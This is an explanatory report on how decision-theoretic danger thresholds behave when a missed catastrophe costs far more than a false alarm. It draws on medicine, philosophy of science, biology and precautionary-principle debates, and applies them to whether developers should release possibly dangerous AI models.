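# How danger thresholds behave when a missed catastrophe costs far more than a false alarm

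## What is a danger threshold, and how do the costs of error set it?

A danger threshold is the probability of harm above which a decision-maker should stop a risky activity. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the facts are uncertain, and doctors, lenders and safety engineers use versions of it. The threshold need not be near 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an airliner that may have a serious engine defect. The passengers lose an afternoon if the airline delays the flight and the engine turns out to be sound, but they may die if it flies and the engine fails. A sensible airline therefore grounds the aircraft even when the engine is probably fine.

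How small the chance of a defect must be before a plane should take off depends on how much worse it is to fly a defective plane than to ground a sound one. Companies that build advanced AI face the same kind of choice whenever they finish a model. A model that can help a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen, and testing never quite settles whether it can.

### Four outcomes and one ratio

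Suppose a developer has a new model ready and can either halt (withhold it) or proceed (release it). The model is either dangerous, meaning that its release would lead to a catastrophe, or safe. The developer does not know which, and can only assign a probability to its being dangerous.

Two actions and two states make four outcomes, and two of the four are errors. A miss is proceeding when the model is in fact dangerous. A false alarm is halting when the model is in fact safe. Here is one invented set of losses, in arbitrary units, where a negative loss is a gain:

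| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | correct halt: 10 | false alarm: 10 |
| **Proceed** | miss: 9,910 | correct release: −90 |

Withholding a model loses 10 units, the value of the wasted training run, whether the model is safe or dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings 90 units of benefit, and releasing a dangerous one does 9,910 units of damage.

The cost of an error is the extra loss it brings over the right choice in the same state. For the miss that is 9,910 − 10, or 9,900. For the false alarm it is 10 − (−90), or 100. The cost ratio, K, is the first divided by the second, which here comes to 99. The rule is then to halt when the probability of danger exceeds

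p* = 1/(1 + K)

where p* is the probability threshold. The justification takes two lines. If p is the probability of danger, proceeding has an expected extra loss of p × (cost of a miss), and halting has one of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Halting is better when the first is larger, which means when p/(1 − p) exceeds 1/K, and that is the same as p exceeding 1/(1 + K).

The threshold is 50% when K is 1, meaning both errors are equally bad. It falls to 1% when K is 99 and to about one in a million when K is 1,000,000.

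*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) credits the formula to Pauker and Kassirer, who worked it out in the 1970s for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might be ill. The doctor's decision to treat corresponds to the developer's decision to halt. Both are protective actions that are wasteful or worse if the danger was never there.

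### Why only the ratio matters

The four numbers in the table affect the decision only through K. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that multiplying every entry in such a table by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, changes no decision. The developer can therefore count in dollars or in lives, from any starting point, without changing the threshold. This also means that the size of a catastrophe alone does not lower the threshold. If a miss and a false alarm both become ten times worse, K and p* stay the same.

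The cost of a false alarm therefore also includes everything that halting gives up. Suppose the developer's safety team counted only the 10 units of wasted training in the table above, reasoning that a benefit nobody has received yet is no loss. Its figure for the cost of a false alarm would fall from 100 to 10, K would rise from 99 to 990, and the threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. The threshold would be about ten times too strict even if the team had judged the danger correctly.

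Elkan found a related mistake in a set of German credit records used as a machine-learning test case. The accompanying table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan objected that these entries don't share a baseline. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both refusals should have the same cost. He checked the table by comparing two sets of four customers. With one customer in each of the four categories, the bank loses 4 units, and with four customers who borrow and repay, it gains 4. The difference between the two sets is therefore 8 units, but the table gives 6.

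This mistake happens not to change the bank's threshold, because the difference within each column is still right, at 5 for a bad loan and 1 for a lost good one. The bank should still refuse a loan when the chance of default exceeds one in six. But if the bank left out the lost profit, refusing a good customer would cost nothing, and its best policy on paper would be to refuse everybody. Elkan gives the general condition that, for both kinds of error, the error must cost more than the correct decision it replaces. Otherwise, the best decision may not depend on the probabilities. A rule that forbids everything can therefore result from a mistake in counting costs as well as from a grave danger.

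### The same rule for evidence

A developer usually has some opinion about whether a model is dangerous before testing it, and updates that opinion with the test results before deciding. The prior is the probability of danger before considering a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of danger, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

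The two combine by multiplication. Write the probability of danger as odds, p/(1 − p), and the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the rule gives its second form, which is to halt when

likelihood ratio > (1 − prior)/(prior × K)

The two forms always agree. The first applies to the developer's final probability. The second sets the standard a test result has to meet, and the developer can work out that standard before running the test.

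Even with the same test and cost ratio, the prior can determine whether a test result should affect the decision. Suppose that a dangerous model would pass a certain safety test 20% of the time and a safe model 80% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, and a fail has a ratio of 4. If K is still 99 and the prior is 1%, the right-hand side of the formula is 1, so the developer should release after a pass and halt after a fail. If the prior is 10%, the right-hand side drops to about 0.09. Even a pass has a ratio above that, so the developer should halt whatever the result. If the prior is 0.1%, the right-hand side is about 10, and even a fail does not justify halting.

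Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same expression for AI releases. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to see whether it will do harm. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The formula gives 0.01, so the regulator should approve the release only if the red-team result is at least a hundred times as probable from a model of acceptable risk as from an unsafe one.

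### When nobody can name the ratio

The formula requires a value for K, which usually nobody knows. Nixon and colleagues regard this as the main reason few doctors adopted it. They propose working backwards from the probability of illness, p, to the cost ratio at which treating and not treating would be equally good, which is (1 − p)/p. At a 20% chance of illness, the ratio is 4, so treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one.

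They apply this to a woman of 40 whose urine contains bacteria but who has no symptoms of infection. Her chance of developing symptoms is about 6%, so the break-even ratio is about 16. Treating her makes sense only if leaving her untreated when she is going to fall ill would be more than 16 times as harmful as giving her antibiotics she does not need. They think it would not be, and recommend watching and waiting. The AI developer can reason the same way. If its staff put the chance of danger at 2%, the break-even ratio is 49, and they need only judge whether a miss would be more or less than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. For many dangers, that is easier than putting a figure on K.

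An observer can also infer the cost ratio from decisions. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) asked language models how likely each of a series of patients was to have a true emergency, and recorded which patients the models would refer. It then estimated the cost ratio that best fitted each model's decisions, given the model's own stated probabilities. An observer could in principle do the same for a company or a government. Anyone who makes such choices with any consistency acts as if K had some value, even if they say that the two errors cannot be compared.

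### Rudner, Jeffrey and who sets the threshold

Philosophers of science were arguing over a version of the question of who should choose K two decades before Pauker and Kassirer. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner published a paper claiming that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. He started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner wrote that how strong it must be depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake" (quoted in Jeffrey, 1956, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*).

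In the terms used above, Rudner claims that p* depends on K. A developer with a K of 99 should be at least 99% sure that a model is safe before acting on that hypothesis, while one with a K of 1 need only be a little over 50% sure. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of error that remains when one accepts a well-supported hypothesis, and Rudner's argument now usually goes by that name. Both kinds of error can be grave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a new drug. If scientists wrongly judge it safe, some patients die of side effects, and if they wrongly judge it unsafe, other patients die because they can't get it.

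Rudner took one of his examples from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. His former doctoral student Jonathan Moreno recalls it in The Hastings Center's *Oppenheimer’s Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn’t the First*. In 1942 the project's physicists built the first nuclear reactor, the Chicago Pile, inside a large city, and they had to be sure enough that they could control the reaction before they started it. Moreno compares this with the 1945 bomb test, before which physicists had to ask whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, an error of low probability but immense magnitude. Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of about three in a million for that probability.

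Richard Jeffrey accepted Rudner's reasoning but rejected his premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should instead report how probable hypotheses are and let others act on those probabilities. His main example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey can use the same estimate of the probability that the vaccine is safe. But the physician should require a higher probability before going ahead, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot serve them both. Jeffrey also argued that applying the strictest standard to everyone gives the wrong answer wherever less is at stake. Similarly, a verdict on an AI model that ten researchers will use on an isolated machine is of little use for deciding whether to publish the model for anyone to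 download.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 2%, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. Heather Douglas has since made a different argument, using studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Experts disagreed over which tissue samples were cancerous, and someone had to choose a method for extrapolating from high doses to low ones. Each of those choices made one kind of error more likely than the other before anyone had a probability to report. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgments, for fundamental practical reasons.

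Jeffrey's division of labour still seems the right one to aim for, even if nobody can achieve it perfectly. But it only passes the choice of threshold to whoever must act on the probability. His physician must give the injection or withhold it, and the probability alone doesn't determine which. Jeffrey observed that someone who tries the ice on a lake cannot arrange to fall in only part way. An evaluation team can report a 2% chance of danger and stop there, but the executive or regulator who receives the report has to decide whether to take precautions, which implies a K above 49 if they do and below 49 if they don't.

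If nobody deliberately chooses a danger threshold, people may use one designed for another purpose. Isaac Levi answered Rudner that scientists follow standards set by their profession, such as the 5% level of statistical significance, and need not weigh consequences case by case. But those standards exist mainly to limit false discoveries, and they protect much less well against missing a real effect. An executive who reads "no significant evidence of danger" as "safe to release" is applying a standard meant for a different purpose, and for a dangerous technology it probably gives too little protection against missing a real danger.

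Someone has to set K, and for most decisions the rule then leads to sensible choices. Problems arise when a miss could kill millions of people, or everyone. Jeffrey noticed a similar problem in Plato, with a large prize in place of a disaster. He calculated that if knowledge is worth 1,000 units, it can be rational to search for it even when the chance that it can be found at all is one in a thousand. He saw the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of heaven is reason enough for faith. In the same way, a large enough disaster can justify precautions even when its probability is tiny. With K at a billion, the developer should halt unless the chance of danger is below about one in a billion, and it is hard to see what test of an AI model could show that. This raises the question of whether the rule forbids everything when K is enormous.

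## What happens to the threshold as the cost ratio grows?

The threshold, 1/(1 + K), shrinks as K grows but stays above zero for any finite K, so some nonzero probability of danger is always low enough to justify going ahead. When K is large, the threshold is almost the same as 1/K, so each tenfold rise in K cuts it to about a tenth.

However, the developer may be unable to get the probability that low. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The developer should then proceed only if the result has a likelihood ratio below 99/K. If K is a million, the result must be at least about 10,000 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Some kinds of evidence can in principle lower the probability of danger as far as needed, but others can lower it only so far, and with those the rule can forbid the developer from proceeding whatever the result.

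### A score that can always be more reassuring

Suppose the developer's test gives each model a warning score. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for safe models and 2 for dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio at a score of x is the height of the dangerous curve divided by the height of the safe one, which equals e^(2x − 2). The ratio is 1 at a score of 1, midway between the two means, and shrinks by a factor of about 7.4 for every point below that. Scores on a bell curve have no lower limit, so a low enough score can give the developer as much evidence of safety as it needs.

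If the prior is 1%, setting this ratio equal to 99/K gives the score above which the developer should halt:

cut-off = 1 − ½ ln(K/99)

| K | Cut-off score | Safe models halted | Dangerous models released | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | −1.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | −3.6 | 99.98% | 1 in 100 million | 0.00005 |

The last column shows how much the test reduces the average loss, compared with the best the developer could do without it. The unit is the cost of one false alarm.

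When the cost ratio K is 99, the two error rates are equal, because dangerous models are 99 times rarer than safe ones and a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm. At 10,000, the developer halts nine out of ten safe models and releases only about one dangerous model in 2,000. At a million, about one safe model in 6,500 scores low enough for release.

The rule still uses the evidence in every row, because there is always some score that would change the decision. The cut-off drops by only 1.15 points for each tenfold rise in K, but hardly any model scores below it once K is large, so the test becomes less and less useful. When K is a billion, the cut-off is about −7.1, and roughly one safe model in a trillion would fall below it. Nobody will ever build that many models, so in practice the rule forbids all of them. At that point the calculation also assumes that the bell curve is accurate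 seven standard deviations from its mean, where nobody has any data.

### A test with a floor

Now suppose the developer has only a pass/fail test. It catches 95% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, and a fail has one of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. A pass is the strongest evidence of safety this test can provide, so 1/18 is its evidence floor, the lowest likelihood ratio any available result can have.

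Call the floor m. After the most reassuring result possible, the odds of danger equal the prior odds times m. If they are still above 1/K, the developer should halt even then, and so should halt after every other result too. The rule therefore becomes a blanket prohibition, meaning that it says halt whatever the evidence shows, once

K > (1 − prior)/(prior × m)

With a 1% prior this comes to 99 × 18, or 1,782. When K is above that figure, the developer should halt whether the model passes or fails. When K is below about 10 (99/9.5), even a fail does not justify halting. The result therefore affects the decision only when K lies between about 10 and about 1,780, where the developer should release a model that passes and halt if it fails.

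The test is just as informative at cost ratios above 1,780 as below. A pass still cuts the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.06%. But the threshold is now lower than that, so the result no longer helps the developer choose.

Take the cost of a false alarm as 1 again, and suppose that K is 1,000. Halting every model costs 0.99 on average, because 99% of models are safe. Following the test costs 0.60, of which 0.50 comes from dangerous models that pass and 0.10 from safe models that fail, so the test saves 0.39. The loss from dangerous models that pass rises with K, and at 1,782 the test no longer saves anything. At a K of 5,000, following the test would cost about 2.6, well over twice the cost of halting every model. A developer in that position should not pay anything for the test, at least for deciding on release.

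The ratio at which the rule collapses into a blanket prohibition depends on the prior and on the quality of the test:

| Prior | Catches 95%, passes 90% | Catches 95%, passes 99% | Catches 99%, passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17,982 | 19,780 | 89,910 |
| 1% | 1,782 | 1,960 | 8,910 |
| 10% | 162 | 178 | 810 |
| 50% | 18 | 20 | 90 |

If the prior is ten times higher, the threshold collapses at a cost ratio about ten times lower. Someone who thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as not will ignore a pass on the original test once a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm, which isn't an extreme ratio.

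Passing 99% of safe models instead of 90% raises the collapse point by only a tenth, while catching 99% of dangerous models instead of 95% raises it fivefold, because the share of dangerous models that pass falls from 5% to 1%. A test that rarely raises a false alarm may still be useless at a high K if it often passes dangerous models.

Some safety tests can shift the odds so little that even their best result stops justifying release at a low cost ratio, K. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget, and calculates it for a common kind of benchmark. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench benchmark, is 0.77 times as likely from the worse model as from the better one. If the prior probability of the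 worse model is 1%, that result cannot justify release once K passes about 130.

### When doctors should treat without waiting for the test

In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer described the same limit in medicine, calling it the "test-treatment threshold". It is the prior probability of illness above which a doctor should treat a patient whatever the test result, because even a negative result would leave the probability of illness too high to withhold treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of tuberculosis care, includes the formula for this threshold. In the notation used here, it is 1/(1 + K × m), which is the collapse formula solved for the prior instead of for K.

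The review gives figures from a study that asked doctors in South Africa about imaginary patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. The doctors' choices implied that they would start treating a stable hospital patient when the probability of tuberculosis reached about 80%, and an unstable one when it reached 3.4%. From these thresholds, the researchers calculated that a rapid genetic test could change the decision for the stable patient if the probability before testing was between 8% and 97%, but for the unstable patient only if it was between 0.08% and 23%. At a probability of 50%, the doctors would therefore use the test result to decide whether to treat the stable patient, but would treat the unstable patient whatever the result, even though the test is equally accurate for both.

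Tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, is a more extreme case because it kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. In *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) work through an example in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 2%, and a negative test has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. From a chart, they conclude that the doctor should treat regardless of the test result if the prior probability is above 20%. Calculating the figure directly gives about 17%. They worry that a negative result will persuade a doctor to withhold treatment when the patient's risk is still too high.

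They also point out that the test may still be worth doing, because it can reveal drug resistance and because a negative result makes other diagnoses more likely, and those may call for other treatments. So a test that has no value for one decision may still be useful for another. For example, a developer that will withhold a model whatever the test shows might still run the test to find out what to fix.

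A less burdensome precaution makes K larger, so the collapse comes sooner. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give an invented example in which 10% of men have aggressive prostate cancer. A test finds 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. By the collapse formula, the test stops being useful when K passes 13.5, a threshold of about 7%. Below that threshold, doctors do better to biopsy every man. A more accurate statistical model, which gives each man his own probability of cancer, remains useful until the threshold falls to 2% or 3%. Vickers and his colleagues think it would be a stretch to set the threshold so low for prostate cancer, where a biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, but they find it plausible for skin cancer, where a biopsy is much safer.

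### Where floors come from

A floor can come from the way testers report a result as well as from the test itself. Take the warning score from the bell-curve example, and suppose the testers tell the developer only whether it was above or below 1. A "below" result covers every score under 1, however low, so its likelihood ratio is an average over all of them, about 0.19. With a 1% prior, the rule then prohibits every release once K passes about 525. A developer who had the exact score would still release some models at that point.

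Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* considers people who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L from bad weather, and who should therefore act when its probability exceeds C/L. He found that a yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead was worth nothing to anyone whose C/L was below 0.2, which corresponds to a K of only 4. Those users did best to protect themselves every day. Probability forecasts of rain from the same centre helped a much wider range of people, since each could choose their own cut-off. Most of the real users whose costs he cites have low ratios, such as 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, though the weather they worry about is not always rain.

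More detailed reporting only recovers what the test has already found. Kaur notes that rescoring or combining a test's results cannot make them more reassuring than the raw results were. Once the report includes everything the test found, lowering the floor further takes better evidence.

Economists who study how people learn from one another also distinguish evidence whose likelihood ratio has a floor above zero ("bounded" signals) from evidence whose ratio has none ("unbounded" signals). *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each, and both are scores between 0 and 1. Adapted to this case, the first score, s, has a likelihood ratio of (½ + s)/(1½ − s), which never falls below one third. The second has a ratio of s/(1 − s), which approaches zero as s does. A developer who saw only the range of the scores could not tell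 the two apart. Yet with a 1% prior, the first would lead to a blanket prohibition once K reached 297, while the second would not do so at any K.

In an information cascade, people choose one after another, and each can see what the others chose. If there is a limit to how strong one person's private information can be, someone who has watched enough people make the same choice will copy them regardless of their own information. The earlier choices outweigh the strongest contrary evidence that one person can have, just as the prior and K do for the developer. If acquiring private information takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop acquiring it. A developer under a blanket prohibition has the same reason to stop testing.

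Bikhchandani and colleagues add that data can never show whether a signal is truly unbounded, because an observer cannot tell whether very informative results are extremely rare or don't exist. They regard the choice between these two possibilities as largely a matter of convenience for social learning. The choice matters more here, because a developer who assumes a perfect bell curve may release a model on the strength of a score so low that nobody has checked what it means. If the testers have examined only a few hundred models, it would be safer to treat the lowest likelihood ratio their data support as the floor.

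### Why most alarms can be false

A rule that halts 90% of safe models can still be responding to the evidence, and it can be the best policy available. The human body's defences also produce many false alarms. Vomiting, panic, pain and fever often occur when they do no good, and doctors can usually suppress them safely. Randolph Nesse, who studies evolution and medicine, asked why natural selection would leave people with defences that so often seem excessive. He answered that a defence should go off mostly when nothing is wrong if it does little harm and the danger it guards against does a great deal. He called this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with frequent false alarms from a smoke detector to make sure of hearing about a real fire. He first set it out with George Williams in a 1994 book and developed it in papers in 2001 and 2005.

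In the later paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories, but if the impala stays and a predator attacks, it loses 300,000 on average. If flight gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000. This is the earlier rule with K = 999. A noise that only just justifies running is therefore harmless 999 times out of 1,000. Nesse recalls on his website that he "could not at first believe" his calculations.

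The figure of 999 in 1,000 applies only to noises right at the threshold. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), a short restatement, uses costs of 100 and 10,000 calories and concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That is too high as an average, because an impala that runs from faint noises also runs from loud ones, which are more likely to come from a lion.

A fuller calculation in the 2005 paper avoids this problem. It uses the same pair of bell curves as the warning score above, with means two standard deviations apart. If half of all cues signal danger and an unprotected attack costs ten times as much as a response, Nesse finds that the animal should respond to 58% of harmless cues. (He used a K of 11, but his table of costs implies 9, which gives 54%.) If the attack costs 1,000 times as much, the animal should respond to 99.3% of harmless cues, and it will miss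 about four dangers in a million. If the attack still costs 1,000 times as much but only a tenth of cues signal danger, the animal should respond to 91% of harmless cues and will miss 0.04% of dangers, and 89% of all its responses will be false alarms.

Nesse then doubles the distance between the two curves, which makes danger much easier to tell from noise. On his assumptions, the response rate to harmless cues falls from 91% to about 20%, though he mistakenly writes that it stays the same and that matters improve only a little. The share of all responses that are false alarms falls from 89% to 65%, as he reports. The animal therefore benefits greatly from better information, even though most of its alarms are still false.

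An impala that runs from nine out of ten harmless noises is still using its evidence, because it ignores the tenth, and it ignores many more when its hearing improves. Under a blanket prohibition, it would run even from silence, and better hearing would make no difference. An outsider who knows only that a regulator halts nearly everything cannot tell whether it is weighing evidence or applying a blanket prohibition. They would have to ask what result would have led the regulator to approve, and whether any test could produce it.

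Many people find such high rates of false alarm hard to accept even when the calculation supports them. In their review, de Rooij and colleagues consider patients with suspected lung tuberculosis whose sputum shows no bacteria under the microscope. They report that, by formal calculation, doctors should treat these patients once the probability of disease reaches around 2% or 3%. Most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation they offer is that doctors mind a death caused by needless treatment more than a death from untreated disease.

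### When the smoke detector principle applies

Nesse says the principle applies only when responding does the animal little harm, failing to respond to a real danger does it great harm, and the animal is unsure whether the danger is there. The defence must also work. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, measures a defence's benefit by how much it reduces expected harm, so a defence that prevents half the damage is worth only half as much as one that prevents all of it. How often danger occurs and how well cues reveal it also matter. Nesse could not find measurements of real cues to put into his curves, but he reasoned that the body must usually be able to tell danger from noise, since our defences are not going off all the time.

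Small costs can also add up. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000. Nesse suspects that the lost parking is worth far more than the easier access. He suggests that towns might be safer if they installed parking meters and gave the money to the fire department.

Nesse's basic model also leaves out the effect of repeated decisions. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) point out in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that the standard formula assumes an animal decides only once. In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy at each step and gains two if it feeds. It dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present, and it can breed once it has stored ten units. The standard theory predicts that the animal should flee more readily when predators are more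 common, but in this model it should flee less readily. An animal that flees has to face the same predators later with less energy, and if predators are everywhere, fleeing every time would use up its reserves.

The formula still holds for each decision, but K is no longer fixed. As predators become more common, the animal's prospects get worse even if it flees, so surviving this encounter is worth less compared with a meal. Caution is again the better response if the danger is likely to pass soon, or if fleeing does not run down the animal's reserves. The smoke detector principle is therefore safest to apply when a false alarm does only small, one-off harm. If each halt leaves the same danger in place and uses up reserves needed for the next one, K may be much lower than a single decision suggests.

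## What if a catastrophe counts as worse than any finite cost?

Some people think no finite value of K is high enough for the worst catastrophes. They hold that human extinction, for example, is worse than any amount of lost income or delayed medicine. The obvious way to express this is to make the loss from a catastrophe infinite. The threshold, 1/(1 + K), then falls to zero, and the developer should halt if there is any chance that the model is dangerous.

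### Why infinite losses cannot rank the options

The threshold falls to zero only if halting removes the danger completely. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% if the developer releases its model and one in a million if it halts, perhaps because a competitor may release something similar. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so releasing and halting have the same infinite expected loss. K doesn't settle the choice either, because the extra loss from a miss is now infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

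*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but each may cause a fatal reaction, with a probability of 20% for the first, 1% for the second and one in 100 million for the third. The doctor should clearly choose the third, yet if a death is an infinite loss, all three drugs have the same expected loss. Standard decision theory permits any option that ties for best, so the doctor may prescribe any of the three. When every option carries some risk of catastrophe, an infinite loss therefore makes every option permissible, rather than forbidding them all as people usually worry it would.

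In *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment*, the philosophers Bartha and DesRoches describe the same problem in conservation. Saving a large region of habitat is better than saving a small one, but someone who gives both an infinite value has to be indifferent between them.

### Lexical priority

The usual fix is to stop adding catastrophic and ordinary losses together. Instead, a decision-maker can compare options by their probability of catastrophe and use finite costs only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The doctor can now rank the three drugs correctly without using any infinite values.

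But lexical priority also gives enormous weight to tiny differences in probability. Suppose that only extinction counts as a catastrophe, and that if a developer releases a model, the probability of extinction rises from 1% to 1% plus one in a trillion. The release would also certainly save a million lives. Since extinction would kill about 8 billion people, the added risk amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. Even if the loss of future generations made extinction a million times worse than that, the added risk would only be as bad as 8,000 deaths. Yet under lexical priority the developer must withhold the model, however many lives the release would save.

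Finite costs would hardly ever matter, because two options rarely have exactly the same probability of catastrophe. If each extra month of testing made a catastrophe even slightly less likely, the developer would always have to test for another month and would never release anything.

Better evidence would not solve this. In the earlier bell-curve example, a low enough warning score could justify release at any finite K. Under lexical priority, no score could justify release if releasing the model adds any risk that withholding it avoids, because a low score reduces that added risk but never brings it to zero.

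### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory, the standard theory behind the threshold rule, excludes lexical priority by assuming the continuity axiom. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) states the axiom for three outcomes that a person ranks as best, middle and worst. Under the axiom, the person values some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as much as getting the middle outcome for certain.

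A developer might rank releasing a safe model as the best outcome, withholding the model as the middle one, and extinction as the worst. It would rather withhold if releasing carries a high chance of extinction, and release if there is no such chance. The continuity axiom requires a chance in between at which the developer is indifferent between releasing and withholding. With the losses in the first table of this report, that chance is 1%, which is also the threshold p*. For this choice, the axiom amounts to the claim that the threshold is above zero.

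A developer with lexical priorities has no such point of indifference. The gamble is worse than withholding the model if the chance of extinction is at all above zero, and better if the chance is exactly zero, because it is then a safe release.

Everyday behaviour gives the axiom some support. Smith points out that many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, even though the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone. If saving lives had strict lexical priority over relieving headaches, they should stay at home. Smith instead proposes letting people disregard risks below a certain size, which has its own difficulties.

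Some philosophers find it obvious that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as a death. Bartha and DesRoches consider it an empirical question whether people have lexical preferences like this one. But even if many people have them, such preferences would not necessarily be a good basis for policy. Most people would accept a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk of extinction to save a million lives, so they already trade the risk of extinction against finite costs.

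### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Much of the public argument over extreme stakes has been about the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harm before science has proved it will occur. The principle emerged in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and now has more than 20 definitions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) sorts the main ones by how strict they are.

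The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, does not mention costs, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

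Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, gave a US Senate committee an even stricter version in 2002. He wanted to prevent activities with a risk of significant damage until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto notes that, read literally, this requires 100% certainty, a higher standard than criminal courts apply. That standard amounts to a danger threshold of zero.

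### Manson and Sunstein against the strong versions

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises the philosopher Neil Manson's 2002 argument that every version of the principle has three parts. Each version specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about whether an activity would cause it, and a remedy, which can be anything from a ban to more research. Manson's "catastrophe principle" combines catastrophic damage with the weakest possible standard of knowledge, so the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require the remedy.

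Manson pointed out that any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe. If a developer withholds a model because it might help someone start a pandemic, there might later be a pandemic that only this model could have stopped. Both outcomes are possible, so the catastrophe principle requires the developer both to withhold the model and to release it. Manson's objection resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's wager, that God might punish people who believe only as a precaution.

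This objection succeeds against a principle based only on what is possible, but it is much weaker against one based on comparing probabilities. If release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and withholding carries a one-in-a-million chance, the two risks do not cancel out. Turner and Hartzell warn, however, that people wanted a precautionary principle for cases in which the science is uncertain, and the more evidence of a threat it requires, the fewer of those cases it covers.

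The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar charge without relying on imaginary scenarios. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing", because strict regulation, inaction and everything in between all create some risk to health or the environment. A regulator who must avoid every such risk therefore has no permissible option.

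Sunstein accepts that even a low risk of disaster can justify precautions, but he objects that the strong principle seems to give guidance only to people who ignore some of the risks. They do this partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. It leads people to notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook what it might provide, much as the safety team in the earlier example counted its wasted training run but not the benefits of release. People also tend to assume that nature is safe, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and forget the side effects of regulation.

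### Three replies

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong principle as a rule about who has to provide the evidence. He argues that it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. Such a burden of proof need not forbid everything. Whether it does depends on how much proof the regulator demands and whether any available test could supply it.

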